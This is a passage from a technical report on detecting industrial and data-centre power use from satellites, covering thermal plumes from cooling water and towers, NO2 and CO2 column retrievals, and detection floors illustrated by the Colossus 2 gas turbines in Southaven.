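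The roofs in the previous section lost about 15 watts per square metre per kelvin in still air. Water loses more because warmer water also evaporates faster. A realistic range is 20 to 50, depending on wind and temperature, and the examples here use 30. At that value, a 100 MW plant warms a pond of 1 square kilometre by 3.3 K on average. Across the full range, the warming is between 2 and 5 K.

Zhang estimates that a plant needs 2 to 8 square kilometres of pond for every 1,000 MW of heat. The pond therefore receives 125 to 500 watts per square metre, enough to warm it by 4 to 17 K. The smallest of these ponds covers 200 Landsat pixels, each 100 m across.

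The best-known example is Chernobyl, where warm water from four running reactors covered more than 10 square kilometres of their shared cooling pond. After the accident in April 1986, thermal images from Landsat 5 showed that the flow of warm water had stopped, which meant that all four reactors had shut down. NASA's *Landsat 5 images of Chernobyl* includes the images from before and after the accident.

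However, a pond 5 m deep takes about eight days to lose two-thirds of its extra warmth, so a satellite could easily miss a shutdown of a day or two.

### Plutonium reactors and cooling towers

In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) asked whether commercial satellites could confirm that military reactors and diffusion plants had closed. High-resolution commercial images were only just becoming available, so they used declassified photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite programme. These photographs showed about as much detail as digital images with 1 m pixels.

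A photograph from September 1971 clearly shows white plumes above 14 cooling towers at Tomsk-7 in Siberia. The towers, about 30 m across at the top, served two reactors with average outputs of about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat. Zhang argues that a wet tower's plume should always be visible from above as it leaves the tower, because the air is already saturated and cools as it rises. Making a useful amount of plutonium takes at least several weeks, so a satellite that returns every few days should detect a reactor while it is running.

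Plume evidence is strong for large, conventional towers but weaker for newer ones, because some designs mix in warm, dry air to prevent a visible plume. A plume also shows only that a plant is rejecting heat, not what kind of plant it is, since a power station's tower looks much like a weapons reactor's.

The same ambiguity affects warm water. Zhang cites work by Jasani and Blackburn on Landsat 5 images of a lake that cooled the reactors at Mayak, in the Urals. The plume of warm water was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in August 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in May 1993, when it was also larger, even though the site's last military reactor had, by Zhang's account, closed in 1990. Other reactors there were probably still running, and the weather may explain some of the difference.

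Cooling towers are harder to detect in thermal images than in visible ones. The Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, compared Landsat 5 images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York, taken on a day when it was running and a day when it was shut down. The thermal images showed no convincing difference between the two days.

Zhang expresses each sensor's threshold as pixel area times the smallest temperature difference the sensor can measure. At Capenhurst, a former diffusion plant in England, each tower top covered about 80 square metres and its plume was about 10 °C warmer than the air, which gives 800 m²·°C. Assuming the air leaves at 4 metres per second, one such tower removes roughly 15 MW. The last column below scales this heat output up to each sensor's threshold.

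| Sensor | Threshold | Heat from towers at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landsat 5 | 7,000 to 14,000 m²·°C | 130 to 260 MW |
| Landsat 7 | 2,000 to 4,000 m²·°C | 40 to 70 MW |
| ASTER | 1,600 m²·°C | 30 MW |

ASTER is a Japanese-American instrument launched in 1999. Brookhaven's 60 MW would have been only about half of Landsat 5's lower threshold. These thresholds allow for sensor noise but not for a patchy background, so the real ones are probably higher. In humid air, the plume spreads well beyond the tower top and is easier to detect.

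A plume that looks warm in satellite images may not be warm. In images published by CIMSS (2014), a satellite research institute in Wisconsin, at least three power-station plumes crossing a cloud layer looked warmer than the surrounding cloud at 3.9 µm but cooler at 10.7 µm. Waste heat would have made them look warmer at both wavelengths, so a likelier explanation is that exhaust particles made the cloud droplets smaller, and the smaller droplets reflected more sunlight at 3.9 µm.

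### Measuring a plant's power from its cooling water

The most thorough attempt to measure power in this way used the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), the American research satellite that photographed Comanche Peak. Its thermal pixels were 20 m across and its visible ones 5 m. Garrett, in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, describes tests at five nuclear plants, which the team chose for their different cooling systems:

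- Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, discharged into the ocean.
- Comanche Peak, in Texas, used a lake.
- Turkey Point, in Florida, used a network of canals covering about 7 km by 4 km.
- H. B. Robinson, in South Carolina, used a lake that the warm water reached through a canal 8 km long.
- Vogtle, in Georgia, used natural-draft towers, in which warm air rises without fans.

For about two years, staff measured the water temperatures at the first four plants, the air inside a tower at Vogtle and the local weather. They got 10 to 33 good images, or 5 to 17 a year.

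Garrett, Kurzeja and colleagues explain in *Ground Truth Measurements Plan for the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI) Satellite* how the water method was meant to work. An analyst first corrects the thermal image for the atmosphere to get a map of surface temperature. A three-dimensional simulation then combines this map with the weather and the shape of the lake or coast to find how much water the plant is discharging. This is possible because the water's temperature affects its movement, as the buoyancy of warm water drives some of the flow. Once the discharge is known, the mixing formula gives the heat.

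The simulations reproduced the shape of Pilgrim's plume both when the current carried it straight out to sea and when it swept the plume along the shore, past the plant's intake. The match is encouraging, but several combinations of flow, temperature and depth could produce a similar shape, and Garrett gives no error for the recovered power.

The temperature errors indicate roughly how accurate the power estimates could have been. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* (Pendergast and Kurzeja, 2002) reports daytime errors at Pilgrim of 2.7 to 3.4 °C for individual buoys and 1.7 to 2.7 °C for the open-water buoys combined. Suppose that a plant warms its water by 10 °C and that the error for the combined buoys applies independently at the intake and the outlet. The temperature difference is then uncertain by 2.4 to 3.8 °C, so the power is uncertain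 by 24 to 38% even if the flow is known exactly. Any error common to the intake and the outlet would cancel, improving the estimate.

Pilgrim was a difficult site because the water temperature changed so much over short distances that a slightly misaligned image could assign the wrong temperature to a buoy's location. The assessment there covers 16 images from August 2000 to July 2001. Results were better at other sites. In *Comparison of MTI Satellite-Derived Surface Water Temperatures and In-Situ Measurements* (2001), the infrared signal was within 1% of the calculated value over the Pacific and 1 to 2% off over a lake. Near a wavelength of 10 µm, a 1% difference in signal corresponds to about 0.6 °C.

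Another error arises because a thermal sensor measures only the water's surface skin, which is less than a millimetre thick and usually kept 0.5 to 1 °C cooler than the water just below by evaporation. The difference can reach 3 °C in heated water, so a warm discharge would look cooler than it is in an uncorrected image. Garrett and colleagues expected their correction to leave a typical error of about 0.3 °C.

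Flow is probably the larger difficulty. If the discharge mixes before an analyst can measure it, the only option, according to the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project, is to add up the extra heat in the warm surface layer. An image does not show that layer's thickness, which depends largely on the wind. At the same temperature, a layer 3 m thick holds three times as much heat as one 1 m thick.

Estimating a tower's power from its white plume is no easier. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, plume volumes estimated from video were typically 20 to 30% larger than simulated ones, and one was twice as large. MTI would have needed a large, steady plume, two views and a shadow on the ground. *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) later applied a simpler model to more than 200 images of a tower with 12 fan-driven cells. According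 to Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), who trained a neural network to improve the model, it captured the average heat output but could not accurately predict individual cases. Averaging many images may therefore work for a plant that runs steadily, but a single image gives a poor estimate of its power that day.

### Tides, currents and depth

Two large coal plants in Xiangshan Harbor, a narrow bay in eastern China, show how much a plume can change. *Temporal and Spatial Characteristics of Thermal Discharge of Xiangshan Harbor* (2025) uses 80 Landsat images, most from 2008 to 2023. For each image, the researchers averaged the temperature of the bay within 10 km of the outlet, excluded water at least 1 °C warmer than that average, and used the temperature of the remaining water as the reference. They then measured the area that was at least 1 °C warmer than the reference.

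At the Guohua plant, near the head of the bay, this area was 0.53 square kilometres during a rising spring tide, when currents are strongest, and 35 square kilometres during a falling neap tide, when they are weak. Under the same neap conditions, the plume of the Wushashan plant, in the middle of the bay, covered 120 square kilometres. Strong currents mix the heat downwards, and at high water the outlets are submerged, which helps the heat disperse before it reaches the surface.

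The study also reports that Guohua's yearly average warm area grew from 11 square kilometres in 2008 to 25 in 2013, and attributes the growth to operating conditions and added capacity. That may be right, but 80 images over 19 years is only about four a year. The tide affects the warm area so strongly that a few images taken at neap tide could produce a similar rise. The study does not include the plants' actual output, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

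Natural differences can also look like a discharge. The water around Guohua is shallow and muddy, so it is warmer than the middle of the bay in spring and summer and cooler in winter, regardless of the plant's activity. Faulkner (2021) lists discharge speed, currents, wind and tides, as well as plant capacity, as influences on a simulated plume.

Plumes are usually easier to see in lakes than in rivers or the sea, because lake water mixes more slowly. Borstad, Brown and colleagues studied the Bruce nuclear station on Lake Huron in *Using Limnological and Optical Knowledge to Detect Discharges from Nuclear Facilities*. In a Landsat 5 image from August 1988, the water near one of the station's two outlets was about 22 °C, 3 to 4 °C warmer than elsewhere along the shore.

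That difference may understate the station's heat. Many stations draw cold water from deep in a lake. If a station warms water from 10 °C to 20 °C, the lake's surface may be just as warm on a summer day. The analyst would then see no plume, even though the station had released all of that heat into the lake.

Visible-light images can help in such cases. In November 1999, a jet of water about 875 m long at the other Bruce outlet showed up because it disturbed the wave pattern. After subtracting the light reflected from the surface, Borstad and colleagues also found a plume of slightly clearer water more than 7 km long. They suggest that this water came from deep in the lake, where there are fewer particles.

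Daily NK (2024), a news outlet that covers North Korea, reported foam and warm coolant entering the Kuryong River on 14 May at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. It was the eleventh such sighting that year, in images with 40 cm pixels. These images cannot measure temperature, so on their own they show only that the pumps were running. However, the discharge stopped from mid-March to late April, when the reactors were reportedly shut down, which supports the idea that it is linked to reactor operation.

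Depth weakens the signal because the heat can mix with cooler water before it reaches the surface. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that heat from a seabed data centre would probably show only in shallow, calm water.

### The smallest discharge that shows

The smallest detectable release of heat into water depends mostly on how fast the water moves. The table gives the heat needed to keep a surface patch 1 K warmer than its surroundings. The pond figure is calculated from the surface coefficient of 30 and an area of ten Landsat pixels. The lake and tidal channel figures are calculated from the mixing formula for an assumed warm layer 100 m wide and 2 m thick.

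| Water receiving the heat | Heat needed for 1 K |
| --- | --- |
| Still pond of 0.1 km² | 3 MW |
| Lake with a current of 0.05 m/s | 42 MW |
| River of 50 m³/s, fully mixed | 209 MW |
| Tidal channel with a current of 0.5 m/s | 420 MW |

A data centre drawing 10 MW could therefore produce detectable warming in a small pond but not in most rivers. These figures apply to monitoring a known site. A search for unknown ones would also pick up warm patches of 1 K or more from sewage works, hot springs and sunlit shallows.

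In cold countries, satellites can detect considerably smaller heat discharges in winter. Open water just above freezing loses roughly 300 watts per square metre to air at −10 °C, so 1 MW of discharged heat can keep about 3,300 square metres free of ice if the warm water stays near the surface. That ice-free area would cover about 33 pixels in an ordinary satellite image with 10 m pixels, and dark water stands out well against snow and ice.

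White plumes can reveal similarly small heat releases in sharp images. At the rate assumed for Capenhurst, a tower opening of 10 square metres releases about 2 MW, and its plume would fill ten 1-metre pixels on a cool, humid day. But hospitals, breweries and large office buildings also use wet cooling towers of about that size, so a search would find a great many of them.

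## Nitrogen dioxide and other combustion gases

A flame hot enough to drive a turbine makes nitrogen oxides (NOx) by combining nitrogen and oxygen from the air. The exhaust has to leave through a stack, even if the plant sends its waste heat into deep water where thermal sensors would miss it. Satellites measure one of these oxides, nitrogen dioxide (NO2), well enough to detect a few hundred megawatts of ordinary gas turbines. But with good exhaust treatment, a gas plant of more than a gigawatt can go undetected.

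### How a satellite measures NO2

NO2 absorbs violet and blue light. A spectrometer in orbit splits the sunlight coming back from the ground and air into narrow bands of wavelength. Soil, haze and cloud change the brightness smoothly from one band to the next, while NO2 absorbs some wavelengths much more than their neighbours, so a computer can fit its known pattern to the measured spectrum. The fit gives the slant column, the amount of NO2 along the path of the light:

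ln(I₀/I) = σ × slant column

I is the measured brightness at one wavelength, I₀ is what the brightness would be without NO2, and σ is how strongly NO2 absorbs at that wavelength.

The light crosses the atmosphere at an angle, and some of the NO2 in its path is in the stratosphere, far above any smokestack. Analysts subtract the stratospheric part and divide the rest by an air mass factor, which accounts for the length of the path and the sensor's sensitivity at each height. The result is the vertical column, the number of NO2 molecules above each square centimetre of ground.

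The air mass factor is the main weakness in these measurements. The atmosphere scatters much of the sunlight back to space before it reaches the lowest air, so the sensor is least sensitive near the ground, where the industrial plants are. Standard processing corrects for this with a coarse global model of how NO2 varies with height. If the model leaves out a power plant, it puts too little NO2 near the ground, and the calculated column is too low. *Top-Down Estimates of U.S. NOx Emissions* compared satellite columns with ground-based spectrometer measurements in August 2023 and found the satellite columns only 9 to 12.3% too low. The errors are much larger close to strong sources. In *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO* (2025), satellite estimates for 14 power plants were about a quarter of what monitors in the stacks measured.

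TEMPO, a NASA instrument in a fixed position above the equator, maps the United States every daylight hour in pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. TROPOMI covers the whole world, but it passes over each place only once a day, in the early afternoon, and its pixels are 3.5 by 5.5 km at best.

NOx lasts between 1 and 12 hours in the air, according to *Quantification of nitrogen oxides emissions from build-up of pollution over Paris*. Beirle, Borger and colleagues, in *Detecting and quantifying NOx point source emissions*, give an average of about 2.5 hours for the plumes of individual sites. In that time, a wind of 5 metres per second carries the gas 45 km, and chemical reactions remove 63% of it. NO2 therefore stays close to its source, and the background stays low. Carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so each plant's plume has to be distinguished from the accumulated emissions of all the others.

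Most NOx leaves the stack as nitric oxide, which these instruments do not measure. Ozone in the surrounding air converts nitric oxide to NO2, and sunlight converts some of the NO2 back. Around midday, the two processes balance at a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of about 1.38. Near a large stack the ozone runs short, so the plume the instruments detect may begin a few hundred metres downwind.

### From columns to emissions

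An average of many NO2 images shows cities and industrial regions but smears out single plants, because the wind carries the plume in a different direction each day. Beirle, Borger and colleagues (2021), in *Catalog of NOx emissions from point sources*, avoided this by averaging the movement of the gas instead of its amount. They scaled the NO2 in each TROPOMI image from 2018 and 2019 up to NOx, then multiplied the column by the wind speed and direction. This gives the flux, the mass of gas that crosses each metre of a line on the ground per second. They averaged the fluxes over the two years and calculated the divergence D, which is the flow out of each small patch of ground minus the flow into it:

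D = E − S

The NOx emitted in a patch equals the net amount the wind carries out plus the amount chemistry removes there. If the wind carries 1.0 kg of NOx per second into a patch and 1.3 kg out, something in the patch emits at least 0.3 kg/s. Pollution from a distant city almost cancels out because it enters and leaves in nearly equal amounts.

The sink term S is the column V divided by the lifetime τ. With a lifetime of four hours, it makes up about half of the Riyadh urban area's estimated emissions but only 13% of a nearby power plant's. The catalogue leaves it out because lifetimes differ from place to place and including it blurs the peaks that mark single plants.

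An automatic search then goes to the highest point on the divergence map. It rejects the point if too many nearby pixels are missing, or if there are large negative values within 30 km, which usually mean the wind data are wrong. It also rejects peaks more than 17 km wide, because these are cities or clusters of plants. Otherwise it fits a bell-shaped hill on a sloping background to the map within 22 km, and the volume of the hill is the emission rate. The search then deletes that area from the map and moves to the next highest point.

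Of 7,250 candidates, 451 passed, and 242 of those matched listed power plants at a median distance of 1.6 km, less than half the width of a pixel. Mountains, persistent cloud and heavy background pollution caused many of the rejections. China has some of the highest NO2 columns in the world, but the catalogue contains only 34 sources there.

### Two catalogues and one detection floor

The catalogue located sources well, but its emission estimates were too low by a factor of two to eight. *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* (Beirle, Borger and colleagues, 2023) made four changes that raised the estimates.

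| Change | Average effect on emissions |
| --- | --- |
| Reprocessed NO2 columns | × 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Air mass factor suited to a plume 500 m above ground | × 1.61 |
| Adding up the divergence within 15 km instead of fitting a hill | × 1.12 |
| Correcting for NOx lost within those 15 km | × 1.40 |

The last correction multiplies the estimate by exp(t/τ), where t is the time the gas takes to travel 15 km and τ is its lifetime. At 5 metres per second, t is 50 minutes, so a lifetime of 2.5 hours gives a factor of 1.40. Together the changes roughly triple the estimates, which are now on average 17% below officially reported emissions at German sites away from cities and 22% below at American ones.

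Version 2 lists 1,139 sources. Of these, 302 have neither a power plant nor a city of 100,000 people nearby, and may be cement works, smelters or other industrial sites. This helps with the cement works that infrared searches miss, because a kiln's exhaust can be detected even when its flame is hidden. The faintest source accepted as a candidate was a Saudi cement factory.

*Pinpointing Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from Space* (2019) put the method's detection limit at about 0.11 kg/s (396 kg/h). The limit falls to 0.03 kg/s (108 kg/h) in ideal conditions, where the ground is bright and there are few clouds, as in the Saudi desert.

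Raising the emission estimates should also raise the detection floors, because the weakest detectable signal now corresponds to more gas. The increase should be less than threefold, because the 2019 study already included some of the corrections. *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations* (Varon, Jervis and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates for one Riyadh power plant of 2,230 kg/h by the 2019 method and 3,900 kg/h by the later one. Scaling the floors by the same ratio, 1.75, gives 0.19 and 0.05 kg/s.

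Version 2 also reduced the noise, partly by using three and a half years of data instead of two, and this lowers the floor again. Beirle and colleagues kept the 2019 thresholds after judging from some examples that they still made sense. They did not remeasure the floor, so it could be anywhere from the old values to almost twice as high.

American data suggest that 0.11 kg/s is optimistic for a search. The catalogue omits 38 US power plants that reportedly emit more than that, nearly as many as the 41 sources that Beirle and colleagues used for their American comparison. The search picked out 36 of the 38 as candidates and classed 26 as point sources, but then rejected those 26 as not significant. An analyst who knew where these plants were could probably measure many of them, but the strict rules that a search needs filtered them out.

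Varon and colleagues found that Landsat and Sentinel-2, which were not designed to measure gases, can map NO2 plumes in their blue bands with pixels of 10 to 60 m. These images separate two large Saudi plants less than 3 km apart, which TROPOMI cannot do. But the sharper images do not lower the detection limit, which is about 500 kg/h even over bright, uniform ground. At the Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming, Varon and colleagues found a plume in only one of 11 usable images from 2020.

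### The gas turbines at Colossus 2

Colossus 2, the gigawatt-scale data centre in Memphis, has provided the most direct test of whether satellites can detect a data centre's own power supply. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) runs it on gas turbines about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. The company started the first trailer-mounted turbines in late 2025 and had 69 on site by August 2026. Only 14 of them had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

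Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the emissions with TEMPO. They selected cloud-free hourly images with winds of at least 3 metres per second and rotated each one around the site so that the wind always blew the same way. This lines up plumes that may be too faint to see in any single image, and averaging two weeks of the rotated images cancels much of the noise. To separate the site's emissions from Memphis's pollution, they subtracted a similar average from before the turbines arrived.

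Gauld and colleagues next added up the NO2 across the plume at several distances downwind, multiplied each total by the wind speed and scaled the result up to NOx. These estimates are too low near the stacks, because much of the gas is still nitric oxide, and too low far away, because some of the NOx has been lost. They therefore averaged only the highest fifth of the estimates.

Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven American power plants that have monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by between 1.44 and 1.89 at individual plants. The satellite and stack figures had a correlation of 0.77, which they considered good enough to justify multiplying the Colossus estimates by 1.78.

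The first plume appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg/h. From March to August 2026 the average was 870 ± 165 kg/h, which is the raw estimate of 489 kg/h multiplied by the correction factor. The December figure is 2.4 times its error, so it would not meet the three-times rule, but the later average does, at 5.3 times its error. A neighbouring power station emits about 21 kg/h, far too little to explain the result.

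In March 2026 the state had issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, all with SCR. Its limits add up to about 47 kg/h, so the measured emissions were about 19 times as high. But the permanent turbines were not yet finished, and state regulators had allowed the temporary ones to run without such a permit, so the ratio mostly shows how much difference SCR makes.

The most important finding for a hidden industry is that Gauld and colleagues could not have detected emissions of 47 kg/h. The permanent plant will have a capacity of about 1.2 GW, according to Desoto County News' *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*. If the plant meets its limits, it could supply one of the largest data centres in the world without producing a plume that this method can detect.

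### A second study with a much lower estimate

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the same site with both TEMPO and TROPOMI. They subtracted the average column over similar ground 10 to 20 km away from the average within 5 km of the turbines. From April to July 2026, this excess was 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre higher than on the same days and hours in the two previous years, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.66 × 10¹⁵. The increase is about half the whole column in earlier years.

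The increase grew with the number of turbines, extended downwind and was strongest in light winds, all of which point to a source at the site. The same method showed no increase at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana, so building work alone does not cause such an increase.

Qiang and colleagues calculated an emission rate without satellite data, by listing the turbines, looking up how much NOx each model emits and allowing for how much each one ran. Their result for April to July is 216 kg/h, a quarter of the TEMPO estimate for roughly the same months.

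Several checks favour the lower figure. In the inventory, turbines without SCR emit 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour (MWh). At that rate, emitting 870 kg/h would take 1,900 MW of these turbines, but Gauld's own count of installed capacity averages only 934 MW. Stack tests on two similar turbines elsewhere found lower rates, 0.36 and 0.38 kg per MWh. Pipeline gas deliveries to the site imply 181 to 309 kg/h for mid-July to September.

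The inventory could be too low, because real turbines may emit more than their specifications indicate and there are no public stack measurements from Southaven. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, reports an estimate of 2,500 tons a year, or about 260 kg/h, from about half of the turbines that lacked permits.

A simple mass balance gives an emission rate between those of the two studies. An extra 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre over a circle 5 km in radius amounts to 66 kg of NO2, or 91 kg of NOx. A wind of 3 metres per second clears the circle in 28 minutes, so the turbines would have to emit about 200 kg/h of NOx to maintain the excess. If the columns are too low by Gauld's factor of 1.78, the rate rises to 350 kg/h. A rate of 200 to 500 kg/h would fit most of the evidence. The satellites clearly detected the plant, but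 the emissions estimated from their data could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Qiang and colleagues also tested whether a search that was not given the site's location would have found it. They searched TEMPO data across the contiguous United States for lasting new peaks. For April to July, Southaven ranked first in most versions of the search and second in the rest, behind a wildfire in Colorado. For August and September, it ranked first among 227,072 grid cells.

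This is better evidence for search than anything in the thermal infrared. But the turbines had a capacity of 1 to 1.8 GW in those months, and most lacked SCR. The search also detects change, so a plant already running in 2024 would not stand out, and one that grew slowly would stand out less.

### Converting emissions to megawatts

The output of the smallest power plant that the method can detect is the detection floor divided by the emission factor, which is the mass of NOx emitted per unit of electricity generated. The table lists this output for the two TROPOMI floors from 2019.

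| Type of plant | NOx per kWh | Floor in ideal conditions (108 kg/h) | Ordinary floor (396 kg/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas plant near Riyadh | 2.0 g | 50 MW | 190 MW |
| Colossus 2 turbines without SCR (Gauld) | 0.93 g | 120 MW | 430 MW |
| Colossus 2 turbines without SCR (Qiang) | 0.46 g | 230 MW | 860 MW |
| Jim Bridger coal plant | 0.33 g | 320 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Gas turbines with SCR (Southaven permit) | 0.039 g | 2,800 MW | 10,000 MW |

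If the floors are really 1.75 times as high, so are all the figures in megawatts.

All the emission factors except Qiang's are emissions divided by installed capacity, not by electricity generated. Gauld's 0.93 g, for example, is 870 kg/h divided by 934 MW of turbines without SCR. If those turbines ran at half power on average, they emitted 1.86 g per kWh generated, and the ordinary floor would be about 210 MW of output instead of 430 MW of capacity.

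The Jim Bridger figure comes from its stack monitors, which recorded 800 kg/h during one hour in August 2020, and its capacity of 2,400 MW. The plant has low-NOx burners. Coal plants without controls can emit several times as much per kWh, so TROPOMI could detect much smaller ones.

TEMPO can detect smaller sources when the site is known. Qiang and colleagues estimate that they could have detected about 100 kg/h at Southaven with four months of spring data. By their emission factor, 220 MW of generation without SCR would emit that much.

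Their measurements also provide a way to convert the excess into turbine capacity without an emission factor. Each extra 100 MW of capacity without SCR raised the excess by 0.16 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. The spring estimate has a standard error of about 0.28 × 10¹⁵, so three standard errors correspond to about 500 MW of installed turbines. The inventory implies that the fleet ran at about 40% of its capacity, so 500 MW of turbines would produce about 200 MW on average, close to the other result. The agreement is partly luck, since the 0.16 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.26.

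TEMPO would therefore probably not detect a data centre drawing 100 MW from turbines without SCR, even if an analyst knew where it was, but it probably would detect one drawing 300 MW.

With SCR, the data centre could be far larger without being detected. Longer averaging could in theory still reveal it. Lowering the detection floor from 100 to 47 kg/h would take about 4.5 times as many independent images, or 18 months of data instead of four, if all the errors are random. But over 18 months, changes in traffic and weather around Memphis could easily be as large as the signal.

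SCR is also cheap compared with what it would hide. Qiang and colleagues put the cost for new turbines at $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne of NOx removed. At that price, cutting emissions from 0.46 to 0.04 g per kWh would cost about 0.6 cents per kWh, or $50 million a year for a gigawatt running constantly. SCR would not look suspicious, because many operators install it to comply with regulations.

A site that runs on grid, nuclear or solar power produces no exhaust on site. If its electricity came from a distant plant like Jim Bridger, another 100 MW of demand would raise that plant's emissions by about 33 kg/h, or 4%. That increase is smaller than the error in a TROPOMI estimate for a single source, which is typically 20 to 40%.

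### NO2 as a measure of economic activity

At known power plants, NO2 follows large changes in output. Beirle and colleagues estimate that emissions from two neighbouring German lignite plants, Niederaußem and Neurath, fell from 1.2 kg/s in 2018 to 0.7 kg/s in 2019 and 0.5 kg/s in 2020, and Germany's emissions register shows a similar fall. Emissions from the Navajo coal plant in Arizona dropped almost to zero after it closed at the end of 2019. Varon and colleagues found 132 plumes from a Riyadh power plant in 13 years of Landsat images. In the Landsat 8 data, the plant's emissions were 1.9 times as high in summer as in winter, probably because of air conditioning.

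Smaller changes are harder to track. In version 2 of the catalogue, the correlation between satellite estimates and reported emissions is 0.96 for six German sources away from cities but 0.64 for 41 American ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the satellite estimates explain, which is 92% for the German sources and 41% for the American ones. Both correlations mix differences between plants with changes over time, so the method, like night lights, may be much worse at tracking growth than at ranking plants by size.

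The emission factor can also change while output stays the same. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* describes falling NO2 over European power plants between 2005 and 2015, when EU rules on emissions were tightening. An analyst who assumed a fixed emission factor would mistake the effect of new exhaust controls for a fall in output. Fitting SCR to every turbine at Southaven would cut the site's NOx by almost 90% without reducing its electricity output.

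The most familiar case of NO2 as an economic signal is early 2020, when columns fell sharply over Chinese and then European cities as lockdowns closed factories and emptied roads. The fall correctly indicated a drop in activity, but it is hard to convert into a figure for industrial output because much of a city's NOx comes from traffic. If traffic and industry each emit half of the NOx, and traffic falls by 60% while industry falls by 10%, total emissions fall by 35%. Using that figure for industrial output would overstate its fall by a factor of three and a half.

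Weather can produce changes of similar size. Gauld and colleagues compared the spring and early summer of 2024 and 2025 around Memphis, before the turbines started. The peak NO2 column was 20% lower in 2025, when the average wind was about 32% stronger. Chinese comparisons for early 2020 must also account for the lunar new year in late January, when many factories close. Analysts can correct for wind and holidays, but an error of even 5 percentage points would be as large as the fall in output in a serious recession.

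NO2 is therefore a better guide to whether a particular plant is running than to how fast an economy is growing. It is most useful when the analyst knows the plant's fuel and exhaust treatment and there are few cars nearby.

### Carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide

SCR does not remove carbon dioxide (CO2), and the amount of CO2 per kWh depends almost entirely on the fuel and the plant's efficiency. That makes CO2 a more dependable measure of power than NOx, but it is hard to detect.

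WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* estimates that 59 of the Southaven turbines (1.4 GW in total) emit 7 to 8 million tons of CO2 equivalent a year, or about 216 kg per second. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a plume 2 km wide would add 0.022 kg of CO2 above each square metre of ground. The air there already holds about 6.7 kg per square metre, so the CO2 column would rise by 0.3%, whereas the same site raised the NO2 column around it by about half.

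The floor depends on how precisely an instrument can measure such a small difference. Suppose it measures each column to within 0.2%, in pixels 2 km across. By the three-times rule, it could detect a rise of 0.6%, which would require about 2,600 MW of these turbines. Averaging 16 pixels along the plume would lower the floor to 650 MW if the errors were independent. For coal, which emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per MWh, the floors would be about 1,400 and 360 MW. So CO2 is a worse signal than NO2 for turbines without SCR, but could be a better one for turbines with SCR.

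Finer pixels help more with CO2 than with NO2. Close to the stack, where the plume may be only 100 m wide, the same emissions would raise the CO2 column by more than 6%. Air Quality News' *Breakthrough in monitoring power plant CO₂ and NO₂ emissions* describes how a German team used the EnMAP satellite to map both gases over individual power plants in Saudi Arabia and South Africa, in pixels 30 m across. The ratio of the two gases gives some indication of a plant's technology and exhaust treatment. Like other instruments with fine pixels, EnMAP is better suited to monitoring known plants than to searching for unknown ones.

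Some industries emit a more distinctive gas, though data centres and most metalworking do not. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) measured nitrous oxide from factories that make an ingredient of nylon, using the Tanager-1 satellite, which has 30 m pixels. EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, provided more days of data but was noisier, so the researchers rotated and averaged its images, much as Gauld and colleagues did.

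Sulphur dioxide (SO2) comes from sulphur in the fuel. A 1 GW coal plant that burns 400 tonnes an hour of coal with 1% sulphur produces about 8 tonnes of SO2 an hour, about 24 times as much as the NOx it would emit at Jim Bridger's emission factor. A scrubber that removes 95% of the SO2 leaves 0.4 tonnes an hour. Over the European plants, SO2 fell more noticeably than NO2 between 2005 and 2010. SO2 is a good signal for old coal plants and for smelters that process sulphur-rich ores, but pipeline gas contains so little sulphur that a data centre running on gas turbines would not show up in SO2 measurements.

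Coverage is improving faster than sensitivity. Europe launched two more NO2 instruments in 2025. Sentinel-4 is designed to observe Europe every hour, as TEMPO does the United States, and Sentinel-5 is designed to cover the globe daily. The planned European CO2M satellites will map CO2 over much wider areas than EnMAP can. If they measure CO2 precisely enough, an operator will no longer be able to hide a gigawatt of gas turbines by cleaning the exhaust, but could still hide the site's power use by connecting it to the grid.

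## Electricity statistics and loads that do not appear in them

A site that takes its power from the grid has no exhaust plume, but its electricity passes through equipment that other people read. Economists use national electricity totals to check reported growth, and utilities compare what they supply with what they sell to find theft. A large industry can still escape both checks, because its use can be a small share of the totals and because a meter records how much power a customer uses but not the purpose.

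### Electricity as a measure of output

Almost every business uses electricity, and utilities count it in order to bill for it, so consumption is a nearly immediate record of activity. Its link to output depends on intensity, the electricity used per unit of output. For small changes:

growth in electricity use = growth in output + growth in intensity

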